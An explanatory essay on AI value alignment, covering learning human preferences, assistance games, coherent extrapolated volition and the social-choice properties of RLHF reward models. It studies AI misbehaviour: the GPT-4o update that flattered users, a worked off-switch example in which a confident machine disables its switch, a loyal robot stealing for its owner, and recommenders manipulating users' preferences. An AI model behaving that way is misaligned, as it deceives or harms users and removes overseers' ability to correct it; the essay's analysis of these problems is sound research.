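In a more recent case, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer they like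 even if it does them no good.

Developers can add a missing item once they notice it. The van's objective could include a penalty for harm to other road users, but it would still leave out noise and the drivers who lose their jobs. A complete list would have to cover everything anyone cares about, with the right weight on each item. Many researchers have therefore tried to have machines learn what people want from their behavior.

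### What behaviour can't show

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is either that they always pick the best option or that they make random mistakes, with serious ones less often. But real mistakes follow patterns. People forget things, plan too few steps ahead and give in to temptation, so a machine has to work out their goals and their errors at the same time.

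Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how good she is at getting it. Suppose Nora takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. She might want to be comfortable and be perfectly good at getting what she wants, or she might want to be uncomfortable and be perfectly bad at it. In the first case, comfort scores +1 and discomfort −1, and she always picks the action with the highest score. In the second, the scores are reversed and she always picks the action with the lowest score, so she makes the same choices.

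The same trick works for any goal. Call the process that turns a person's goals into behaviour a planner, *p*, and call her reward function *R*, so that her behaviour is *p*(*R*). Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*),

so the two Noras act alike in every possible situation. Watching her for longer doesn't help. The proof already allows the machine to know exactly what she would do in any circumstances.

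A preference for simpler explanations would not lead the machine to reject the second one, even if it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. By this measure the two explanations are about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the goal adds only a few symbols. Some silly explanations are among the simplest, such as that Nora wants nothing and just has fixed habits, or that her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does.

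The true explanation is probably much longer, since it has to describe all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to get such details right. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a strange enough language could make any explanation short.

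A capable machine that mistakenly accepted the second explanation would hide Nora's umbrella whenever it rained. People don't make this mistake about each other, because they assume that others are at least fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and point out that nobody can derive them from observation alone. Asking Nora what she wants doesn't remove the need for them, because her answer is also behaviour, and under the second explanation it would be false.

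One modest assumption is enough to exclude the second Nora, but other cases are more contentious. A man who loses money every week at a casino may enjoy the risk or misjudge the odds, and people who know him well can disagree about which. Ideas about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day.

### A machine that doesn't know what we want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that machines should never treat their objective as settled. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) lists his three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values. It starts out uncertain what they are and never becomes completely certain. It learns about them from people's choices.

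Researchers study this idea with *assistance games*, in which a human and a machine share one reward function but the machine doesn't know what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use a very small assistance game to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human veto it. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

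| What the machine does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a human who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 | 4 |

Deferring is worth more than acting because the human stops the plan mainly when it is bad. A switch that tripped at random would have no such value. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even though nobody has programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

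In this example, deferring beats acting as long as the human's chance of making a mistake is smaller than the machine's chance of being wrong about the plan, which is 40%. But the machine's chance of being wrong falls as it learns. If it becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring to the human, who errs a fifth of the time, is worth only 7.5, so the machine will disable the switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm for humans with several kinds of limited rationality that the machine must be uncertain about the human's utility to leave the switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

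A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Ignoring humans becomes dangerous when the machine is confident and wrong. If its list of possible human goals leaves out the real one, more evidence may only make it more confident in a false one, and it will stop deferring when someone needs to correct it.

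Deferring also requires an estimate of how often the human errs, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A machine that assumed people were perfectly bad at getting what they want would expect them to veto every good plan and allow every bad one. Deferring would then be worth −4, and the machine would do better to carry out the plans they vetoed.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the target gets harder to specify as the gap in ability between machine and human grows. An adult might look to a very capable machine the way a toddler looks to us. The toddler may not seem to pursue any consistent goal, and we could make her seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

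Recent work has made assistance games more practical. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons, while its environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly when only the human can see the state of the world. It gives efficient learning methods for both players that, over enough rounds, earn at least about 63% of what the best possible pair of strategies would have earned, and it proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee assumes the human follows the prescribed method, which real people may not do.

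### Loyal machines and impartial machines

A machine that serves only one person may harm others. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which Robin Hanson quotes at length in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell considers a robot, Robbie, that cares only about the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet is indifferent to other people, Robbie might steal from bank accounts for her. Making Harriet liable for the damage would only teach Robbie not to get caught. Even if we could prevent outright crimes, Robbie would find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line. Russell says people do less of this because they have some moral understanding or aren't ingenious enough to find the loopholes.

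An impartial Robbie might leave Harriet's dishes in the sink and go to help a stranger who needs him more, so nobody would buy him. Russell suggests that Robbie could have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid, or that society could compensate her for the time he spends on others.

Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. This is true, but how much harm he would do to others depends on the weight. If Robbie counts Harriet's gains one and a half times, he will take something worth 10 units to her even if strangers lose 14, but not if they lose 16. A completely loyal Robbie would take it however much they lost.

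Hanson's stronger objection is that Russell seems to imagine only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Loyal robots would then cause no more trouble than clever human servants do. This is plausible for owners with roughly equal machines, but this arrangement, like trade, offers little to anyone who has nothing to spend. That is a poor result if equal preferences should count equally, though it might be safer than giving one impartial machine control over everybody.

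Russell wants machines to use a model of everyone's preferences instead of simple fixed objectives, such as a navigation system's aim of minimising travel time. Hanson also doubts that we need such an expensive change, because he thinks we know too little about future systems to justify it. If those systems turn out to be many narrow services, none may have enough scope to do the damage Russell fears.

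A machine that serves many people also gives them a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people first work for themselves, choosing among several options, and a robot then uses what it has seen to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone can influence the robot by choosing options she doesn't like, but this lowers her own payoff in the meantime. Suppose Ann loses 3 units for each day she pretends, and would gain 20 units from steering the robot. If she works for two days before the robot takes over, she loses 6 units by pretending, so it is worthwhile. If she works for ten days, she loses 30, which is more than she would gain, so she does better to choose honestly.

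In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people's work straightforwardly reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own efforts. This gets around Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting, but only while people still do much of the work. The more the machine does for them, the less reward they lose by giving a misleading demonstration, compared with what they could gain from it.

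### Changing people instead of the world

A machine can also satisfy preferences by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health instead of nagging her, because soothing satisfies her more. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

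Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of an agent's choices so that each action can change the person as well as the world. The person's cognitive state, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores to use.

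In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted, he scores each further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, the total is 0. If it adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period have a similar incentive.

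In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI could push him to become one, but once he does, he will hate it. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to test eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should serve, and when.

| The system serves | Why this is attractive | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | She is the one living through it | It converts Bob |
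| Her final preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even faster, since his objections never count |
| Her initial preferences | Changing them seems to bring no benefit | It locks in early mistakes, and makes Derek a poet who hates poetry |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | She can still grow and change | It can't help her improve on that course, and still pushes Derek |
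| Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It excludes influence | Often it can do nothing at all |
| Her preferences at the very next moment | It can't plan a long manipulation | It offers clickbait, and is less capable |
| One "correct" set of preferences | It has a fixed standard | Someone must choose the set, and the system may still change her |
| Only what all her possible selves like at least as much as inaction | No self is worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

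Looking further ahead makes converting Bob worthwhile for the system, but shortening its time horizon isn't a general solution. A system that looks further ahead will also avoid clickbait, which pleases a user now but makes her trust the recommendations less.

The last rule in the table applies the unanimity condition to the different people one person might become. It usually protects the status quo, as does a rule that gives every citizen a veto. Present Bob rejects being shown conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. That seems right, but if we keep all the numbers and replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and would come to love, the same rule forbids the lessons. The scores are identical in the two cases, so anyone who approves of the lessons but not the conspiracy theories is using some further idea of what makes an influence legitimate.

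Bob's preferences about being changed might help, since he may welcome being taught and object to being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such preferences directly. But these preferences can change too, and Bob may end up grateful to the system that changed him. He would then see no reason to switch it off, so Russell's uncertain machine avoids this problem only if it gives weight to the objections Bob had before it changed him.

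These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They assume that the system knows all of Bob's possible preferences and exactly how its actions would affect them, so better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

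### Asking what we would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes giving the machine a question about our preferences and letting it work out the answer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. It turns the informed-preference account into an instruction to a superintelligent machine.

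The inputs are the people now alive and everything the machine knows about them, perhaps including a complete record of the state of each brain. The machine then predicts what they would want if they

- *knew more*, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- *thought faster*, as someone building an elaborate contraption to reach a banana might see a much easier way after another week's thought;
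- *were more the people they wished they were*, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing, his volition doesn't include the murder;
- *had grown up farther together*, because people form their values partly by talking to one another.

People can also have wishes about the procedure. If Fred wouldn't want one of his desires to count, the machine leaves it out. The procedure can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

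Yudkowsky names three things that can make the answer unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to you as you are now. He thinks people should usually act only on short-distance guesses about each other, because we are bad at guessing and too ready to interfere with others for their own good. Society makes exceptions, such as for parents and their children, but he calls these dangerous and says we should not trust a politician who claims to know what someone really wants despite that person's protests.

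### When people don't agree

The machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes but not making everyone eat them. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

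Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but people would probably still disagree about pizza toppings. An AI following CEV should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. On this account, a version of CEV that found no agreement even about the paperclips would have a bad definition of extrapolation. The account also warns that developers who kept trying new definitions would probably stop at the first one whose remaining flaws they couldn't see.

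Critics doubt that agreement goes much further than that. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people have the particular moralities of their own cultures, not a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. Laukkonen and colleagues don't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint either. CEV doesn't require people to agree about everything, so these doubts don't refute it. But the less people agree, the less the machine may do, and where they disagree CEV no longer determines which world is best, though a preference consequentialist wanted an answer for those cases too.

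What people agree on may also be a problem. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV relies entirely on human wishes, so if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, the machine would deceive people. A preference consequentialist may accept this, since she thinks only preferences could make deception wrong. She should worry more about Derek, because Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a rule that serves one "correct" set of preferences, and such a rule can be right about what an idealised Derek would want and still make the actual Derek miserable. Yudkowsky's caution about positive steps reduces this risk, but somebody has to write that rule too.

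### What designers can't delegate

Seth Baum's argument that designers can't leave standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI applies to CEV too. Designers have to decide whose volition to extrapolate and how to extrapolate it. Yudkowsky wants people to reflect together because he expects this to make them nicer. But groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy has come from people working largely alone. Designers must choose between group and solitary reflection and decide how long it lasts.

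Reflection may not improve people's values. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and humanity should die out. Baum supposes that Benatar didn't want this before he reasoned about it. The example shows that counting people's reflective views instead of their ordinary ones is a moral choice, though one case can't show that reflection usually makes values worse.

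Combining the results involves further choices. Suppose one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If neither would trade their principle for anything, the machine may end up with two conflicting preferences of infinite strength. It can cap the strength of preferences, but that misrepresents what both people believe.

Arbital describes a mistake that could have been far worse. Nick Bostrom has suggested settling conflicts between moral theories by having their representatives bargain, and one version assumes that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen party gets its way. Thomas Cederborg applied this to people. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth about

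0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore accept almost any deal, including one that gave the 1% control of nearly everything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random choice, and doubts that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, is competent to build CEV. Arbital in any case recommends CEV only for a later system, after a first AI with a much more limited task.

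The best reply to Baum is that some design choices impose much less on other people than others. Otherwise, designers would impose no more by making themselves emperors than by choosing any other option. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is much fairer than extrapolating only the designers' own, and people who expect to disagree about the answer may still accept this way of finding it. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle it by experiment. Baum partly accepts this reply, since he grants that using society's views can reduce how far designers impose their own.

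The comparison with physics is too favourable, because physicists agree about what counts as evidence, while people disagree about what would make someone wiser. CEV's ability to revise itself helps only if the people it starts with would want the right revisions. Designers could test how much their choice of starting point matters by comparing the results of several reasonable ones. For example, they could extrapolate the wishes of humans alone, and then those of humans and hens together. If both procedures led to opening the cages, the choice between them would make no difference to the hens. If only the second did, the designers' decision about whom to include would determine the hens' future.

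## What do present AI training methods aggregate?

A company that trains an AI system on many people's judgements has to combine them somehow, even if nobody there thinks of this as choosing a voting rule. The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and has three steps:

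1. People, often called raters, read a prompt and two possible answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a function that scores answers, so that the differences between scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
3. Developers train the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The second step needs a formula that connects scores with choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of answers *y* and *z*, the chance that a rater prefers *y* is

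1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If 55 of 100 raters choose *y* and 45 choose *z*, the lead that fits best is the natural logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2.

The third step can turn a small lead into a large one. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*t* × *r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *t* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model gave *y* and *z* equally often, and *y*'s reward is higher by 0.2. If *t* is 1, the trained model gives *y* 55% of the time, which matches how often raters chose it over *z*. If *t* is 10, it gives *y* 88% of the time, and if *t* is 20, 98%.

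Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when raters are judging which of two sums is correct, for the same reason that Condorcet trusted large juries, but much less so when some raters want a friendly answer and others want a blunt one.

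### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the 100 people who ranked worlds A, B and C are now raters, and A, B and C are three answers to the same prompt. Each rater compares every pair and always chooses the answer she ranks higher. The rewards that fit their choices best are roughly these:

| Answer | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| C | 109 | 0.12 |
| A | 102 | 0.03 |
| B | 89 | −0.15 |

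The two columns rank the answers in the same order, and this is not a coincidence. Define an answer's Borda score as its chance of winning against an answer drawn at random from the pool. If the reward model predicts that C wins less often than it really does, raising C's reward improves the fit. If it predicts that C wins more often, lowering C's reward does. So at the best fit, every answer's predicted average equals its real one:

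Borda(*y*) = the average, over answers *z* in the pool, of 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))).

The right-hand side rises with *r*(*y*) and is otherwise the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments. The result assumes that developers know the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

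Here the reward model predicts that 52% of raters would choose C over A, although 51% of them choose A. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three votes exactly, and the best fit reverses the majority result between A and C.

A method that follows the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be a good way to avoid offence, but critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on which other answers are in the pool.

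According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, and discard the size of the majority. The scores then follow a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. With the same 100 raters, this apparent data cleaning changes the winner to A, because A beats both B and C. Neither version puts B first, although B had by far the highest total when the 100 people scored the options.

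### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose 55 raters prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and 45 prefer *z* to *y*. If these are the only two answers, *y* gets the higher reward. Suppose we then add *z′*, a near-copy of *z* that everyone ranks just below *z*.

| Group | Ranking | Points for *y* | Points for *z* | Points for *z′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 raters | *y*, *z*, *z′* | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| 45 raters | *z*, *z′*, *y* | 0 | 90 | 45 |
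| Total | | 110 | 145 | 45 |

Now *z* has the higher reward, although nobody has changed her mind about *y* and *z*. Near-copies are rare in elections, but language models produce them constantly. Developers sample the answers in the pool from a model, which may phrase its most common answer in dozens of slightly different ways.

Copies that are as good as the original can also change the ranking. Suppose the developers add eight paraphrases of A, generated by the model that wrote the answers, to the pool of A, B and C, and raters split evenly between A and each paraphrase. A gains 50 points from each, for a total of 502. C gains only 49 from each, because 51 raters prefer A's content to C's, so it ends with 501 and falls behind A.

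Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting has this weakness and proposed weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Near-copies then share the weight that one answer would have had, so the eight paraphrases no longer help A. Their guarantee assumes that people's choices change smoothly as answers change, so that two almost identical answers split the vote almost evenly. It therefore doesn't cover *z′*, where everyone prefers one near-copy to the other. In that case, halving the weights of *z* and *z′* would still leave *z* ahead of *y*. Somebody must also decide how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording would treat two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as near-copies, even though their meanings are opposite.

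### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets more points. But this protects people only if each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models can't do this because they must score answers that no rater has seen. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

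Luise Ge and co-authors studied reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that for a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, there are cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another and the fitted model scores the second one higher. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose answers differ in frankness and in how well they cite sources:

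| Answer | Frankness | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, slightly better sourced | 0 | 0.01 |
| Frank | 1 | 0 |
| Very frank, well sourced | 2 | 1 |

All 100 raters like sources. Sixty of them also like frankness, and rank the answers from the bottom of the table to the top. The other 40 dislike frankness more than they like sources, so they rank the slightly better-sourced plain answer first, then the other plain answer, the frank one and the very frank one. The best-fitting weights are about 0.29 for frankness and −0.07 for sources, so the reward model scores the worse-sourced plain answer above the better-sourced one, although all 100 raters prefer the better-sourced one.

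The negative weight comes from the other comparisons. The frank answer and the very frank one each beat the plain one by 60 to 40. But a model that gives frankness a positive weight predicts a bigger win for the very frank answer, which has twice as much of it. The fit brings this prediction back down towards 60% by putting a negative weight on good sources, which the very frank answer has. The comparison between the two plain answers could correct this mistake, but they differ so little in their sources that it hardly affects the fit.

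Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. The proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice. Large reward models also learn their features during training instead of using fixed ones, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

### What the votes don't reveal

A preference consequentialist wants to know how much people gain from one answer rather than another, and comparisons may not contain that information. Suppose a third of people prefer *y* to *z* with a reward gap of 4, and the other two-thirds prefer *z* with a gap of 1.05. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the first group choose *y* 98% of the time and people in the second group 26% of the time, so overall *y* gets 50% of the vote. It would also get 50% if everyone were indifferent. But in the first case, switching from *z* to *y* brings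 an average gain of

(4 − 2 × 1.05) / 3 = 0.63,

and in the second it brings nothing. If we reverse all the gaps in the first case, the vote is still 50% and the switch brings an average loss of 0.63.

This happens because the formula gives little weight to increases in an already large gap. Someone with a gap of 4 already chooses her favourite 98% of the time, so doubling the gap hardly changes her vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises with any formula in which the chance of choosing an answer is not a straight-line function of the gap.

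*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility can be lost because of this ignorance. It assumes that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a number β, the same for everyone, determines how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. If a method's distortion is 2, it might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

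Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with a newer method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't reduce the comparisons to one score per answer. It treats training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt and the one whose answer more people prefer wins. Developers look for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If a majority prefers one answer to every other, the model always gives that answer, but if there is a cycle, it mixes answers. Asked what to build on the plot of land, a model trained on the three councillors' preferences would say park, library and pool a third of the time each. Any option an opponent proposed would beat one of these, lose to another and tie with itself.

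For large β, the worst cases are as follows:

| Method | If the model may move any distance from the original | If developers limit how far it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |

In the last cell, distortion can even be unlimited for a given β if developers choose the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The exact lower bound is

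(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β)),

which is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. In the second case, even the best method might give people only about 39% of what was possible.

Distortion gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes carry information about how much they care. Take the 100 people again, and divide their scores by 10 to get utilities. If β is 5, the 51 people who mildly prefer A to B choose B 12% of the time, while the 49 who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. B therefore beats A by 55% to 45%. B also beats C, and both RLHF and Nash learning correctly choose B, which has the highest total utility. If β is 100, almost nobody makes a mistake, and A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%. The votes then contain almost no information about how much people care, so Nash learning chooses A, which has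 the lowest total, even though Nash learning has the best guarantee in the worst case. RLHF chooses C, which has the highest Borda count but a much lower total than B.

The assumption that everyone has the same β puts people's utilities on a common scale, which preferences alone can't do. But it also means that a rater who clicks carelessly will look like someone who hardly cares which answer she gets, and a meticulous rater will look like someone who cares a lot. If carelessness is more common among tired or badly paid raters, the method will underestimate how strong their preferences are.

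### Asking each person twice

Developers could also record who made each comparison and ask each person more than one question. In the example with an even vote, suppose everyone compares *y* and *z* twice and makes mistakes independently each time. If all of them are indifferent, half will give the same answer both times. In the divided population, about 73% will, so the developers would know that people care. They still couldn't tell which group cares more, because reversing all the gaps would produce almost exactly the same answers.

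Comparisons between different pairs can reveal more. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results on people whose utilities depend on known features of an answer. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then maximise the sum of utilities, the Nash product or another measure of their choice. With only one comparison per person, it can be impossible to use such a measure even to choose between an answer everyone finds tolerable and one that divides them.

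The extra question doesn't help if developers pool everyone's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound of about β/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes two or more comparisons, because neither method takes into account which comparisons came from the same person.

Knowing who is asking also lets a company give different people different answers. Suppose half of all users value answer *y* at 1 and *z* at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any model that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, while one that can tell the two groups apart can achieve 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to train one model that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, and gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to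 the population as a whole. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the group that did worst, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the actual average was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Giving each group the answer it likes works well for coffee, since nobody else has to drink what you order. But if the dispute is about whether anyone should get instructions for building a bomb, this approach settles it in favour of the people who want them.

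### Who makes the comparisons?

All these methods count only the people who provide the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in RLHF when people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. If the training prompts resemble those in use, the model affects each person, on average, exactly as if it drew a rater at random for every question and answered as she would. This fits the Borda result, since an answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater picks it over a random alternative. Under the same conditions, someone who labels twice as many comparisons has twice the influence.

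Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined what a wider group of people want. They analysed the PRISM survey, in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. The sample includes census-representative groups from Britain and the United States. The researchers sorted the replies by the values people mentioned. These four show how differently opinion can divide:

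| Value | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or showing bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that close to half of the respondents requested. The next most common, a group that includes helpfulness and friendliness, came up in 23% of replies. Respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive. A model could satisfy all of them when asked for the boiling point of water, but not when asked a contested political question.

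Many respondents attached conditions, for example that the AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that choices between two answers can't capture such distinctions. This seems too strong. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so with enough examples it could learn that a friendly tone suits one request and not another. But if two people type the same prompt and want different tones, a single score for each answer can't reflect both preferences.

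The researchers also checked 50 of the conversations that people in the survey had with language models. Twelve of the models' answers made factual claims, and nine of the twelve contained at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but it shows how people who want the truth can train a model to give less accurate answers. RLHF records only the user's choice, whereas an informed-preference theorist would say that these users wanted the accurate answer and misidentified it.

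These figures reflect what came to mind during a short survey. Replies averaged 40 words, so a respondent who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. Two people independently coded a tenth of the replies and agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also includes few people from poorer countries.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the effect of disagreement on total utility in four existing collections of choices. The largest group they describe is 2,387 people from five countries who compared answers from language models. The smallest is 19 people connected with a food charity, who each made 45 choices about where donations should go. In the other two collections, people chose which patient should receive a kidney and whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers estimated each person's utilities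 from that person's choices, then calculated how much total utility would be lost by following a randomly chosen person instead of maximising the sum.

| Choices about | People disagree mainly about | Loss from following a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | How much each factor matters | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | Which features are good | 26.0% |
| Food donations | How much each factor matters | 31.0% |
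| Self-driving cars | Which features are good | 41.8% |

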